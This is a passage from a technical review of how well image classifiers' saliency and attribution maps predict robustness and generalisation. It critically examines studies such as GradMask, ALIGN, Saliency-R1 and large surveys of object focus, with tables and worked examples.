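Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training with a small budget left clean accuracy about the same as standard training did, but made the gradients sparser and their $\ell_1$ norm much smaller. Among their networks, a sparser map could therefore accompany either equal or lower clean accuracy. The sparsity reflected the attacks used in training and was not evidence that the network distinguished the classes better.

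## What happens to robustness and generalisation when the maps are trained

Researchers can test whether cleaner gradients make a network more robust by including the saliency map in the training objective, then measuring the network's performance under attack or on unfamiliar data. But such training always changes something else too. It may shrink the gradient, introduce expert-drawn masks, or add training images. A suitable control is therefore needed to tell whether any improvement came from the map or from the other change.

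### Training a gradient to look right

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, give a reason to suspect a close link between robustness and perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients that people recognise as showing features of the class. They altered images step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. With a standard convolutional network, this generally produces a grainy version of the original. Earlier work had found that with an adversarially trained network, it produces a picture that resembles the chosen class. Kaur and colleagues obtained the same effect with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to many copies of the image and returning the most common answer. They take this as support for the hypothesis that robust classifiers in general may have perceptually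 aligned gradients.

The converse question gives *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) its title. A direct test would train a network to have such gradients without showing it any attacked images. For each image $x$ and class $i$, this requires a target $g_i$, such as the direction from $x$ towards a typical image of the class. One simple loss for the purpose is

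$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_i\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla f_i(x),\,g_i\big)\Big).$$

The cosine compares only directions, so the second term is zero whenever every gradient points along its target, however long the gradients are. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the targets for the two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicted class leads by 1. If both gradients have length 1, the gradient of the lead is (1, −1), which has length 1.41. If the network is also nearly linear around the image, an $\ell_2$ attack has to move the image by about 0.71. With gradients of length 10, a move of about 0.07 is enough. Alignment is perfect in both cases, and the maps look identical once plotting software rescales them, even though the second network can be fooled by a change one-tenth the size.

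If the maps for every class are trained to match the photograph itself, the network can satisfy the penalty by adding the same function of the input to every logit. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the network may end up no more robust than before. Targets that differ between classes prevent this.

If training a network's saliency maps to match targets does improve accuracy under attack, the gain could come from the direction of the gradients or from their size. Two control networks would help separate these explanations. The first would be trained with a penalty on gradient size alone, tuned until its gradients are as small as those of the aligned network. The second would be trained with the targets shuffled between images. If the aligned network is more robust than both controls, the direction of its gradients matters. If it is only as robust as the first control, their direction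 adds no robustness.

The choice of attack also matters, because PGD follows the gradient and this training alters the gradient directly. A small, rapidly oscillating term like the one Srinivas and Fleuret describe could make the gradient look as desired and misdirect the attack while hardly changing the predictions. The network would then seem robust until someone tried an attack that doesn't use gradients.

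### Choosing an attack to shape the map

Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, shape the map through the attack they use in training. Relying on the duality between perturbation norms and gradient norms, they replace the fixed attack budget with a cost $h(\delta)$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-h(\delta)\Big].$$

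Limiting the change to each pixel during training favours maps with a few bright pixels, while limiting the total change to each patch favours maps with a few bright patches. A third option, the elastic net, ignores pixel changes below a threshold and penalises those above it more heavily as they grow, which should make the sparse pattern more stable.

The team trained EfficientNet networks on ImageNette. The table shows some of the results. DiffROAR is given in percentage points and averaged over several fractions of the pixels.

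| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 1.81 | 89.04 |
| Pixel limit, 0.01 | 0.57 | 2.95 | 90.46 |
| Pixel limit, 0.05 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 84.13 |
| Pixel limit, 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.97 | 78.85 |
| Patch limit, 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 83.80 |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.57 | 3.24 | 87.67 |

With the smallest pixel limit, the maps became sparser and accuracy rose slightly. With a limit ten times as large, the maps were sparser again, but accuracy dropped by 11.6 points and DiffROAR fell almost to the level of standard training. The sparsest maps in the table therefore come from the least accurate network, and they separate informative from uninformative pixels hardly any better than the standard network's noisy maps. Across the three networks with pixel limits, accuracy fell as the maps became sparser, so sparsity was not a guide to feature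 quality in the sense of clean accuracy.

Gong and colleagues also report greater robustness, but they mean that the maps are harder to change. They attacked images to alter the maps and measured how much of each map stayed the same. The maps from their networks changed much less than those from the standard network. This doesn't measure how easily an attacker can change the predicted class. Their networks may well resist such attacks too, since they were trained on attacked images, but then the training would explain both the robustness and the maps.

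The team tried to produce the same structured maps without adversarial attacks by adding a gradient penalty to ordinary training. For small perturbations, this should be almost equivalent to adversarial training. In the published examples, however, the penalty failed to produce structured maps, which the team attributes to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Differences in results between a gradient penalty and adversarial training may therefore reflect how well each objective was optimised, as well as what it rewards.

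The same method can also pull a map towards the places where experts look. For a set of bird photographs with recorded gaze, Gong and colleagues gave each pixel a weight $a_i$, which is negative where the gaze score exceeds half of its maximum and positive elsewhere. They then shifted each pixel by $2\varepsilon a_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss. To a first approximation, the network minimises

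$$\ell + 2\varepsilon\sum_i a_i\,g_i^2 ,$$

so it benefits from small gradients on the background and large ones on the parts of the bird that experts examined. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency and gaze maps rose from 33.4% to 50.6%. Accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

This objective could reduce adversarial robustness. A larger gradient on the bird's head brightens the map there, but it also makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the head, which an attacker can alter as easily as the background.

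### Pushing attribution into a mask

For distribution shift, the most thorough experiment comes from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They began with the common assumption that a map can reveal when a network relies on a misleading clue. If so, training a network to keep its attribution inside the relevant region should improve its performance on data where the clue no longer works. For each training image they had a mask $m$ that equals 1 in the relevant region and 0 elsewhere, and they used it in four ways:

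- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the mask.
- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalises the squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities outside the mask.
- ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference between the network's features for the shuffled image and for the original.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the classifier to make this impossible.

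GradMask and RRR act directly on the map. The GradMask penalty is

$$\lambda\,\left\|\frac{\partial\,|f_0-f_1|}{\partial x}\odot(1-m)\right\|_2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. RRR looks similar but has an extra factor. With two classes, the gradient of $\log p_0+\log p_1$ equals $(p_1-p_0)\,\nabla(f_0-f_1)$, so the penalty vanishes when the network is undecided and is strongest when it is confident. A softmax shift changes neither penalty.

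The team also trained a control on images with shuffled backgrounds, without any penalty, and tested it on ordinary images. This masked control received the same information about which pixels were relevant as the other methods, but its training didn't use saliency maps or compare features. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the team trained each version from ten random seeds. To score a map, they kept as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contains and computed their intersection over union with the mask.

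The first experiment used artificial images that contain either one or two crosses, and the number of crosses is the class. In the training images, a small box is in the bottom right corner when there are two crosses and in the bottom left when there is one, so its position is enough to identify the class. In the validation and test images, the corners are swapped. A network that has learned only the box's position gets every test image wrong and has an AUROC of 0.

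The standard network did that. ActDiff and the adversarial method learned to use the crosses, although the adversarial method had trouble converging. GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best performance, but they kept the network from relying on the box. Across all seeds, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also had a higher AUROC, as one would expect if maps were good at revealing shortcuts. The masked control was an exception, because it generalised well even though its integrated gradients still highlighted the box, which it had never seen intact during training.

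### Two chest X-ray tasks

The relationship disappeared on real images. In one task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, but in the validation and test sets 90% came from NIH. Networks trained on these collections often highlight the patient's shoulder, so the team used a circular mask to exclude the edges of the picture. The other task was to recognise pneumonia, where the misleading clue was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks for this task were boxes marking the affected areas.

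The table gives average AUROC on the test sets and the overlap between the mask and the input gradient.

| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked control | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
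| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUROC and the saliency map. The masked control had the highest AUROC, but its overlap was slightly below the standard network's. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask had by far the best overlap, but its AUROC of 0.49 was no better than guessing.

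Across the six rows, the correlation between AUROC and overlap is about 0.4 for the heart and −0.2 for pneumonia, but with so few points neither is clearly different from zero. Viviano and colleagues plotted every seed separately and found no positive relationship on the X-rays like the one with the crosses. The masked control's results varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.09 on the heart task and 0.16 on pneumonia, so its lead on the heart task is uncertain. It still did about as well as ActDiff and GradMask on that task, without their improvement in the map.

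The team also repeated both tasks without the misleading clue. On the heart task, GradMask again improved the map, raising its overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUROC only rose from 0.93 to 0.94. On pneumonia, none of the methods improved on the standard network's AUROC of 0.76, and the masked control dropped to 0.50.

These repeats provide some evidence in favour of maps, because the misleading clue affected them. The standard network had a lower overlap when it trained with the clue than without it (0.40 against 0.48 for the heart, and 0.10 against 0.17 for pneumonia), and its average map showed more reliance on the shoulders. But once the team intervened, a better map was no longer a sign that the problem had gone.

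For all the methods, the team chose settings and stopping points on validation images in which the clue was already reversed, as it was in the test images. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the AUROC values are probably higher than a hospital could reach, because it would not know in advance how its data will change.

### Faults inside the correct region

A map can reveal a fault by its location only if the fault is confined to part of the image. The box in the corner is confined this way, but a difference between two X-ray machines may affect the whole picture, including the heart. Suppose an X-ray has only two pixels, one inside the mask and one outside. The inside pixel has the value $h+b$ and the outside pixel has the value $b$, where $h$ is +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and $b$ is the brightness of the machine, which is +2 at one hospital and −2 at the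 other.

In the training set, every sick patient comes from the hospital with the bright machine and every healthy patient comes from the other hospital. The inside pixel is 3 for sick patients and −3 for healthy ones, so a classifier that uses only that pixel is always right, and its map lies entirely inside the mask. In the test set, the hospitals are swapped. The inside pixel is now −1 for sick patients and 1 for healthy ones, so the classifier gets every patient wrong.

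A classifier that subtracts the outside pixel from the inside pixel always recovers $h$, so it is right in both sets. Its gradient is (1, −1), so half of its attribution lies outside the mask. GradMask would penalise this classifier but not the one that fails. A network may need evidence from outside the marked region to correct for a disturbance inside it.

Viviano and colleagues likewise note that their methods can't remove a misleading feature within the mask. They add that a network can learn filters from inside the mask that also respond to similar patterns outside it, which may explain why attribution still appeared there at test time. They tested only small medical datasets with large shifts, and caution that other settings might show a stronger relationship.

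### Masks that a network learns

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, report more favourable results with a method called ALIGN. It needs no masks from experts, because a second network, the masker, learns to produce them. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the masker outputs a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big)^2,$$

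where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The loss is small when the classifier is confident with only the highlighted part and not with the rest. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier trains in alternation with the masker, and one of its loss terms pulls its Grad-CAM map towards the mask. It also trains on blends of two images from the same class.

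The paper proves that a classifier that ignores the background is less sensitive to a change of domain, provided the object looks the same in both domains and only the background differs. This condition holds for the box beside the crosses but not for the two X-ray machines, so the proof applies only where location is a good guide.

To test the method, the team trained networks on one collection of photographs and tested them on others without retraining. They used VLCS, which has four collections with the same five classes, and Terra Incognita, which has photographs of wild animals from four locations. Each dataset gives 12 pairs of training and test collections. The comparison included three other methods that use maps. Saliency-guided training, which Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi proposed in 2021, teaches the network to give the same prediction when pixels chosen by their gradients are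 hidden. DRE keeps maps consistent when the data change, and SGDrop counters a network's tendency to focus on too little of the image.

The table shows averages over the 12 pairs, calculated from the individual results that Hong and colleagues report. All figures are percentages.

| Training | VLCS, accuracy | VLCS, AUROC | Terra Incognita, accuracy | Terra Incognita, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
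| Standard | 64.6 | 73.4 | 31.1 | 47.6 |
| Saliency-guided | 63.4 | 68.8 | 33.7 | 46.9 |
| SGDrop | 60.5 | 68.7 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| DRE | 64.2 | 72.4 | 32.7 | 48.0 |
| ALIGN | 65.9 | 72.0 | 31.8 | 53.3 |

ALIGN has the best average accuracy on VLCS, where it came first in 8 of the 12 pairs and was less accurate than standard training in the other four. Its best results were with networks trained on LabelMe, which reached 96.6% on Caltech101, against 90.0% for standard training. On Terra Incognita, it came first in only one pair and was less accurate than standard training in six. Measured by AUROC, however, ALIGN has a clear advantage on Terra Incognita and a small disadvantage on VLCS. These results don't support the team's claim that ALIGN is consistently better than the other methods under domain shift.

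Results for the other methods don't suggest a simple rule either. Saliency-guided training improved average accuracy on Terra Incognita and reduced it on VLCS. On new images from the training collections, it was less accurate than standard training in seven of eight cases. SGDrop, which discourages narrow focus, had the highest accuracy on Terra Incognita and the lowest on VLCS.

To test what the masks contribute, Hong and colleagues removed the term that aligns the Grad-CAM map with the mask. ALIGN was more accurate than this version on six of the eight collections. However, the published scores for the version without alignment are all identical to DRE's, so they may not come from a separate run.

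The comparisons with other masks are more informative. The team replaced the learned masks with those of SAM, a general-purpose program that divides images into objects, and in a separate test used the brightness of each pixel as the mask. They conclude that even these masks are better than none, but on VLCS the SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four collections and the brightness masks lowered it on three. On the remaining collection, VOC2007, the network trained with brightness masks reached 86.90% and the one trained with learned masks reached 86.91%. Brightness has no special connection with the object, so the gain there can't depend on attribution that covers the object.

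On the other three datasets, learned masks did better than brightness by 0.1 to 2.4 points, which suggests that the mask's content matters. But the team does not report how much results varied between runs. It also made these comparisons only on images from the training datasets, so the source of ALIGN's gains on unfamiliar datasets remains unclear.

### Human attention and relevant regions

In work from 2026, researchers have trained the maps of transformers with data from people. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tuned a ViT-B/16 on 10,000 photographs with records of where people looked, which came from mouse clicks instead of eye tracking. The map is an attention rollout. It multiplies the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final token, from which the classification head computes the class. The loss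 is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(z,z_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\text{human map},\text{rollout}),$$

where $z$ and $z_0$ are the final tokens of the tuned and the original network, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. Only the self-attention weights, about a third of all the parameters, could change.

Knights included a control that is missing from the studies by Viviano and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues. He tuned another copy of the network on the same human maps after shuffling them between photographs, so it received the same amount of human data but the maps no longer matched the images. The network tuned on correctly matched maps agreed better with people than both this control and the original network on all five measures he used. It also favoured small objects over large ones, as people do, whereas the original network slightly favoured large ones.

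Tuning the network didn't change its accuracy. Knights compared the tuned and original networks using Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They favoured "no difference" by 222 to 1 on ImageNet, 243 to 1 on corrupted images, and 89 to 1 on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary in viewpoint, rotation and background. He presents this as alignment without a loss of accuracy, but the more human-like maps also did not make the network any better at handling corrupted or unfamiliar images.

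The loss partly guarantees this outcome. Its first term keeps the final token close to the original, and the classification head can't change, so the predictions have little room to get better or worse. The experiment therefore shows that training can change this kind of map almost independently of the predictions, but not what would happen if the features were free to change too. The maps also changed only modestly. A completely even map of this size has an entropy of 15.61 bits. Training lowered the maps' entropy from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, while the human maps averaged 14.99.

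When Knights applied a similar procedure to the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 80.3% to 68.7%. The maps' correlation with the human maps also fell, from 0.39 to 0.11. Since the training made the maps less human-like instead of more, the loss of accuracy is not evidence about the effect of human-like attention.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, worked with vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They used about 8,000 questions, each with a box around the part of the image that one needs to answer it. For every question the model generates eight responses, and the training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A response earns rewards for a correct answer, for the required format, and for the share of its attribution that falls inside the box:

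$$R_{\text{saliency}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{box}}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

The scores $s_i$ estimate how much each image patch contributes to the words of the answer by way of the model's written reasoning.

The main control is the same training without the saliency reward. When training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method outscored the control on all ten benchmarks. This is the best evidence so far that training a map can help. Across the nine benchmarks that use a common scale, the average rose from 67.1 to 68.6. More than half of this gain came from SalBench, which tests much the same skill as the training because it includes finding the odd one out among similar objects. On the other eight benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points.

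The control lacks both the boxes and the saliency reward, so it can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the added supervision. The boxes mark where the answer is, and that information may help by itself. A version rewarded only for saliency, and not for correct answers, still averaged 68.0. Shuffling the boxes between images, as Knights did with his human maps, would show whether the correct location matters. Rewarding the model for stating the box's coordinates would supply the same information without a map.

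The control's maps also improved. The share of attribution inside the boxes was 19.3% for the original model, 25.3% for the control and 30.1% for the full method. Training that rewards correct answers can therefore move attribution towards the relevant region without using the map. In that case, the better map is a result of the better answers.

Gong and colleagues also tested the model with random noise. When they added noise to whole images in a benchmark that tests whether a model reports objects that are not there, the fully trained model stayed ahead of the original (86.9 to 85.1 at the lower noise level). When they added noise only to the relevant region, the original model's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.8%, and the trained model's fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. The team takes the larger drop as confirmation that the trained model relies more on the relevant pixels. That conclusion is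 reasonable and supports the map's faithfulness, but it also means that the model with the better-placed map was less robust to noise in the region its map highlights.

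## Surveys across many models

Hundreds of trained image classifiers are freely available, so researchers can check whether focus and performance are correlated in networks that nobody trained for that purpose. They score each network for focus and for accuracy or robustness, then calculate the correlation between the two scores. Some surveys measure focus with attribution maps, but the largest measures it by changing the photographs' backgrounds.

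### Object focus in 326 classifiers

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They scored each network on nine qualities: accuracy, adversarial robustness, robustness to image corruption, robustness to new kinds of image such as sketches, calibration error (the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy), balance between classes, object focus, shape bias (a preference for shape over texture when the two conflict) and number of parameters. They left out explainability because any score would depend on the explanation method as well as the network.

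To measure object focus, the team used images by Xiao and colleagues (2021) that show each object on a new background. In one set, the background comes from another photograph of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random class. If the network's accuracy on the two sets is $A_{\text{same}}$ and $A_{\text{random}}$, then

$$\text{object focus} = 1 - (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}).$$

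A network that scores 85% with same-class backgrounds and 79% with random ones has an object focus of 0.94. Both sets of images contain flaws from the cutting and pasting, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely removes their effect. Object focus is meaningful only alongside accuracy, because a network that guesses at random loses no accuracy when the background changes and so gets a perfect score of 1.

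Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between object focus and every other quality except calibration error. Apart from calibration and the number of parameters, the qualities tend to improve together. Networks that depend less on the background tend to be more accurate and more robust. This supports the intuition behind choosing networks by their maps, but the result did not use attribution maps. A well-placed map would indicate these other qualities only if it reliably showed how little the network depends on the background.

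The team also compared matched groups of networks that differ mainly in one respect. The table shows how the average scores changed in six of these comparisons. Adversarial robustness is the share of clean accuracy that remains under attack, averaged over PGD and a single-step attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Change | Networks per group | Object focus | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
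| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.12 → 0.52 |
| 600 epochs with a modern training recipe | 19 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.12 → 0.47 |
| Features learned without labels, then full training | 25 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.16 → 0.24 |
| Features learned without labels, new final layer only | 13 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| B-cos layers | 12 | 0.93 → 0.90 | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.21 → 0.17 |

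Adversarial training more than quadrupled robustness without improving object focus, so greater focus can't explain the gain. The long training recipe seems to do the same, but most of its gain disappears under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, where networks trained with the long recipe scored 0.05 and adversarially trained ones 0.68. When the team re-ranked all the networks by robustness to AutoAttack, the top five were all adversarially trained. Their object focus was 0.94 or 0.95, about the same as many networks with almost no robustness to AutoAttack.

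B-cos layers are meant to make networks easier to interpret, and B-cos networks did well in the localisation tests by Gairola and colleagues. In the survey, however, they did worse than the matching standard networks on all three kinds of robustness. They scored 0.26 on corrupted images, compared with 0.58 for the standard networks, and their accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.77. Hesse and colleagues suggest that forcing the weights to align with the input limits what the network can express.

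Caron and colleagues (2021) found that transformers trained without labels produce attention maps that closely follow the outlines of objects. But the networks in the survey that combined such features with a new final layer depended more on the background than ordinary networks did. Hesse and colleagues conclude that attention maps may not be reliable explanations.

### A selected group of good networks

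The survey's shorter tables list object focus and adversarial robustness for recommended and popular networks. The five networks with the highest overall scores have an object focus between 0.94 and 0.97 and an adversarial robustness between 0.21 and 0.28. Among six popular networks, object focus lies between 0.93 and 0.96, but robustness ranges from 0.03 for ResNet-50 to 0.32 for the largest CLIP model. One could read these numbers as evidence that focus is unrelated to robustness, since robustness varies much more than focus does.

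However, the five top networks vary too little in object focus to show whether the two scores are related. The correlation between the scores is −0.12 across all five, but 0.94 without EVA02-B/14, the network with the highest object focus. With only five networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Rounding alone can move each object focus score by 0.005, and the scores span only 0.03.

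Restricting the range also weakens a correlation that really exists. Suppose the correlation is $r$ among all networks, and the spread of object focus in the selected group is a fraction $u$ of the full spread. If the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation within the group is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $u = 1/3$, this gives 0.24. The team chose the top five networks by overall score, which creates a further distortion because object focus and adversarial robustness both count towards that score. A network that is weak on one must be strong on something else to reach the top five, and this can produce a negative correlation within that group even if there is none across all networks.

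### Designs that give more faithful maps

The survey left open how network design affects the maps themselves. Hesse and colleagues had examined this in their 2024 study with the patch-deletion test. They first compared 23 attribution methods, most of them on a ResNet-50, with 16 patches per image. Among the methods that work on any network, integrated gradients with a uniform baseline instead of a black one did best, but its attributions had an average rank correlation of only 0.25 with the effects of deleting patches. Adding SmoothGrad lowered the scores of the methods the team combined it with, so the cleaner maps were less faithful at this scale. Discarding the attributions' signs also lowered the scores of the better methods.

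Two networks designed to be explainable, a B-cos ResNet-50 and BagNet-33, did much better, with BagNet-33 reaching 0.80. BagNet-33 classifies small patches of the image separately and combines the results, so each patch's contribution is easy to determine. But after the extra training that the test requires, BagNet-33 is more than 8 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The team then varied the design of standard networks and looked for changes that affected most attribution methods in the same way:

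- Maps were most faithful for VGG-16, less so for ResNet-50 and least for the transformer ViT-B/16.
- Deeper ResNets had less faithful maps, and so did a wider one.
- Removing batch normalisation made the maps more faithful, and removing the remaining bias terms helped almost all methods further.

The result for bias terms is plausible, because biases contribute to the logit without belonging to any pixel.

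Maps computed after the softmax scored lower than maps of the logit for almost every method. The test favours logit maps because it measures how much the logit falls when a patch is missing. The result doesn't show that logit maps better explain why the network chose one class over another, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Lerma and Lucas, who generally favour gradients taken after the softmax.

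The best score any attribution method achieved on a network tended to fall as the network's accuracy rose. More faithful maps therefore did not indicate better features, as measured by clean accuracy. They may instead indicate simpler computation, which is easier to describe with one number per patch.

In a small test of robustness, Hesse and colleagues also deleted from each image the single patch whose removal did the most damage. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

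| Network | Complete images | Worst patch deleted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 68.37 | 55.21 | 13.16 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.81 | 38.26 | 37.55 |
| VGG-16 | 72.07 | 46.31 | 25.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.92 | 53.97 | 22.95 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.74 | 64.55 | 18.19 |

BagNet-33 and the B-cos network both have unusually faithful maps, but BagNet-33 loses the least accuracy in the table and the B-cos network loses the most. The transformer, whose maps are the least faithful of the three standard networks, is the most accurate in both columns. The team ran this test to check their extra training, not to rank networks by robustness, and five networks are too few to establish a general rule.

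### Map placement and sensitivity to noise

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues examined whether a well-placed map indicates that a network relies on the object. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with a hand-drawn mask for every object. They froze each pretrained network's features and trained a new linear head on them using the same procedure, which avoids the differences between heads that Gairola and colleagues found. All the networks exceeded 90% accuracy.

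The team then added random noise either to the object or to its background and measured the accuracy in each case, $a_{\text{fg}}$ with noise on the object (the foreground) and $a_{\text{bg}}$ with noise on the background. With $\bar a$ as the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so networks don't score higher simply because they tolerate noise well or badly. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, RFS is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. If the figures are 95% and 85%, the gap is half as large, but RFS is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. A negative value means noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

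Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, far below standard ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy on images with the backgrounds painted grey. Their greater dependence on the background is surprising because earlier work had linked background reliance to vulnerability to attack. It doesn't contradict the BlockMNIST results of Shah and colleagues, because the uninformative block in those images is unrelated to the class, whereas water is a useful clue that an image shows a ship.

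Moayeri and colleagues compared these measurements with saliency maps by calculating how much each network's Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object masks. The average overlap was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed widely. Four other measures of map placement gave no consistent ranking either. DeiTs, which are transformers trained on a smaller dataset with heavily altered images, had a much lower RFS than ordinary vision transformers, even though DeiT maps generally overlapped more with the object. Adversarially trained ResNets also had well-placed maps but low foreground sensitivity.

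The maps were more useful for finding the networks' faults on particular images. When the team sorted photographs by how little of the attribution fell on the object, they found networks that used water to recognise ships, and twigs and bird feeders to recognise birds. An average over all classes can hide such faults. Map placement also differed much more between classes than between networks, so a comparison of two networks on a few photographs may depend mostly on which objects the photographs show.

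Noise is an imperfect test of what a network normally uses, because it may add misleading patterns as well as hide real ones. The 2025 survey replaced backgrounds instead of adding noise, and it included transformers and newer convolutional networks. It found that adversarial training hardly changed object focus. The effect of adversarial training on background reliance may therefore depend on the architecture and the test. The mismatch between the regions Grad-CAM highlights and the networks' measured sensitivity is still a problem for ranking networks by their maps.

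### Agreement with people

Researchers can also score a map by how closely it agrees with what people consider important. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 ImageNet networks with records from ClickMe, an online game in which players marked the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognise the object. They computed the rank correlation between each network's input gradients and the players' maps. They then divided it by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two groups of players, so a score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

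DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with people, at 38%, and agreement declined among networks more accurate than it. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the study at 85.8%, had 22% agreement, the same as BagNet-33, which was 63% accurate. Agreement with people therefore did not distinguish these two networks, even though ConvNeXt made fewer than half as many mistakes.

As a control, the team averaged all the players' maps and used the result, which is brightest near the centre, as the map for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than this average map did. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map can look well placed without reflecting anything about the particular image.

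The decline in agreement with human maps is compatible with the 2025 survey, in which more accurate networks had greater object focus, because the two scores measure different things. ClickMe players often marked an animal's face, so a network that uses the whole body and ignores the background would have high object focus but only moderate agreement with people. Fine-grained noise in the input gradient also lowers the rank correlation with human maps, and the amount of noise varies between architectures.

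Accuracy and agreement do not have to conflict, despite the decline. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an extra loss that compares their gradients with the players' maps at several levels of detail. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy by 4%. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose substantially, but its accuracy hardly improved. Without the extra loss, the team's training settings reproduced the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16. They report no such check for the transformer, so part of its accuracy gain may have come from the new settings. The added supervision could also account for some of the gain, as in *Saliency-R1*.

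The team also tested how networks use the marked parts. They showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important pixels were visible, and gave them about half a second to decide whether each picture contained an animal. BagNet-33 had the most human-like pattern of correct answers among the ordinary networks, despite its low accuracy. The transformer trained on human maps also became more human-like in this test, although it had not been trained on the task.

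### Networks with a limited slope

The doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) connects human-like explanations to robustness through 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does:

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \|x-x'\|_2 .$$

If the sign of $f$ decides between two classes and $f(x) = 0.5$, no change to $x$ with $\ell_2$ norm below 0.5 can reverse the decision. This limit applies to every attack, including those not yet invented.

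One way to train such a network comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Among all 1-Lipschitz functions, the training looks for the one with the largest difference between its average outputs on two classes, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[f(x)].$$

This maximum equals the smallest average distance that the images of $Q$ must move to become images of $P$. Suppose each class consists of one two-pixel image, (3, 4) for $P$ and (0, 0) for $Q$. They are 5 apart, so $f$ must rise by 5 along the line from $Q$'s image to $P$'s. Its gradient there is (0.6, 0.8), which points directly from one image to its partner in the other class. With real photographs, a map of this gradient should show what would have to change for the image to belong to the other class, which people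 may find easier to recognise than scattered specks.

Fel reports a link between the robustness of such networks and explanations that agree with human reasoning. The limit on the slope guarantees the robustness, and the optimal-transport objective gives a reason for the readable gradients. The link therefore resembles the one for adversarial training, where robust training leads to cleaner maps. The link doesn't show that an unknown network with human-like maps has a limited slope.

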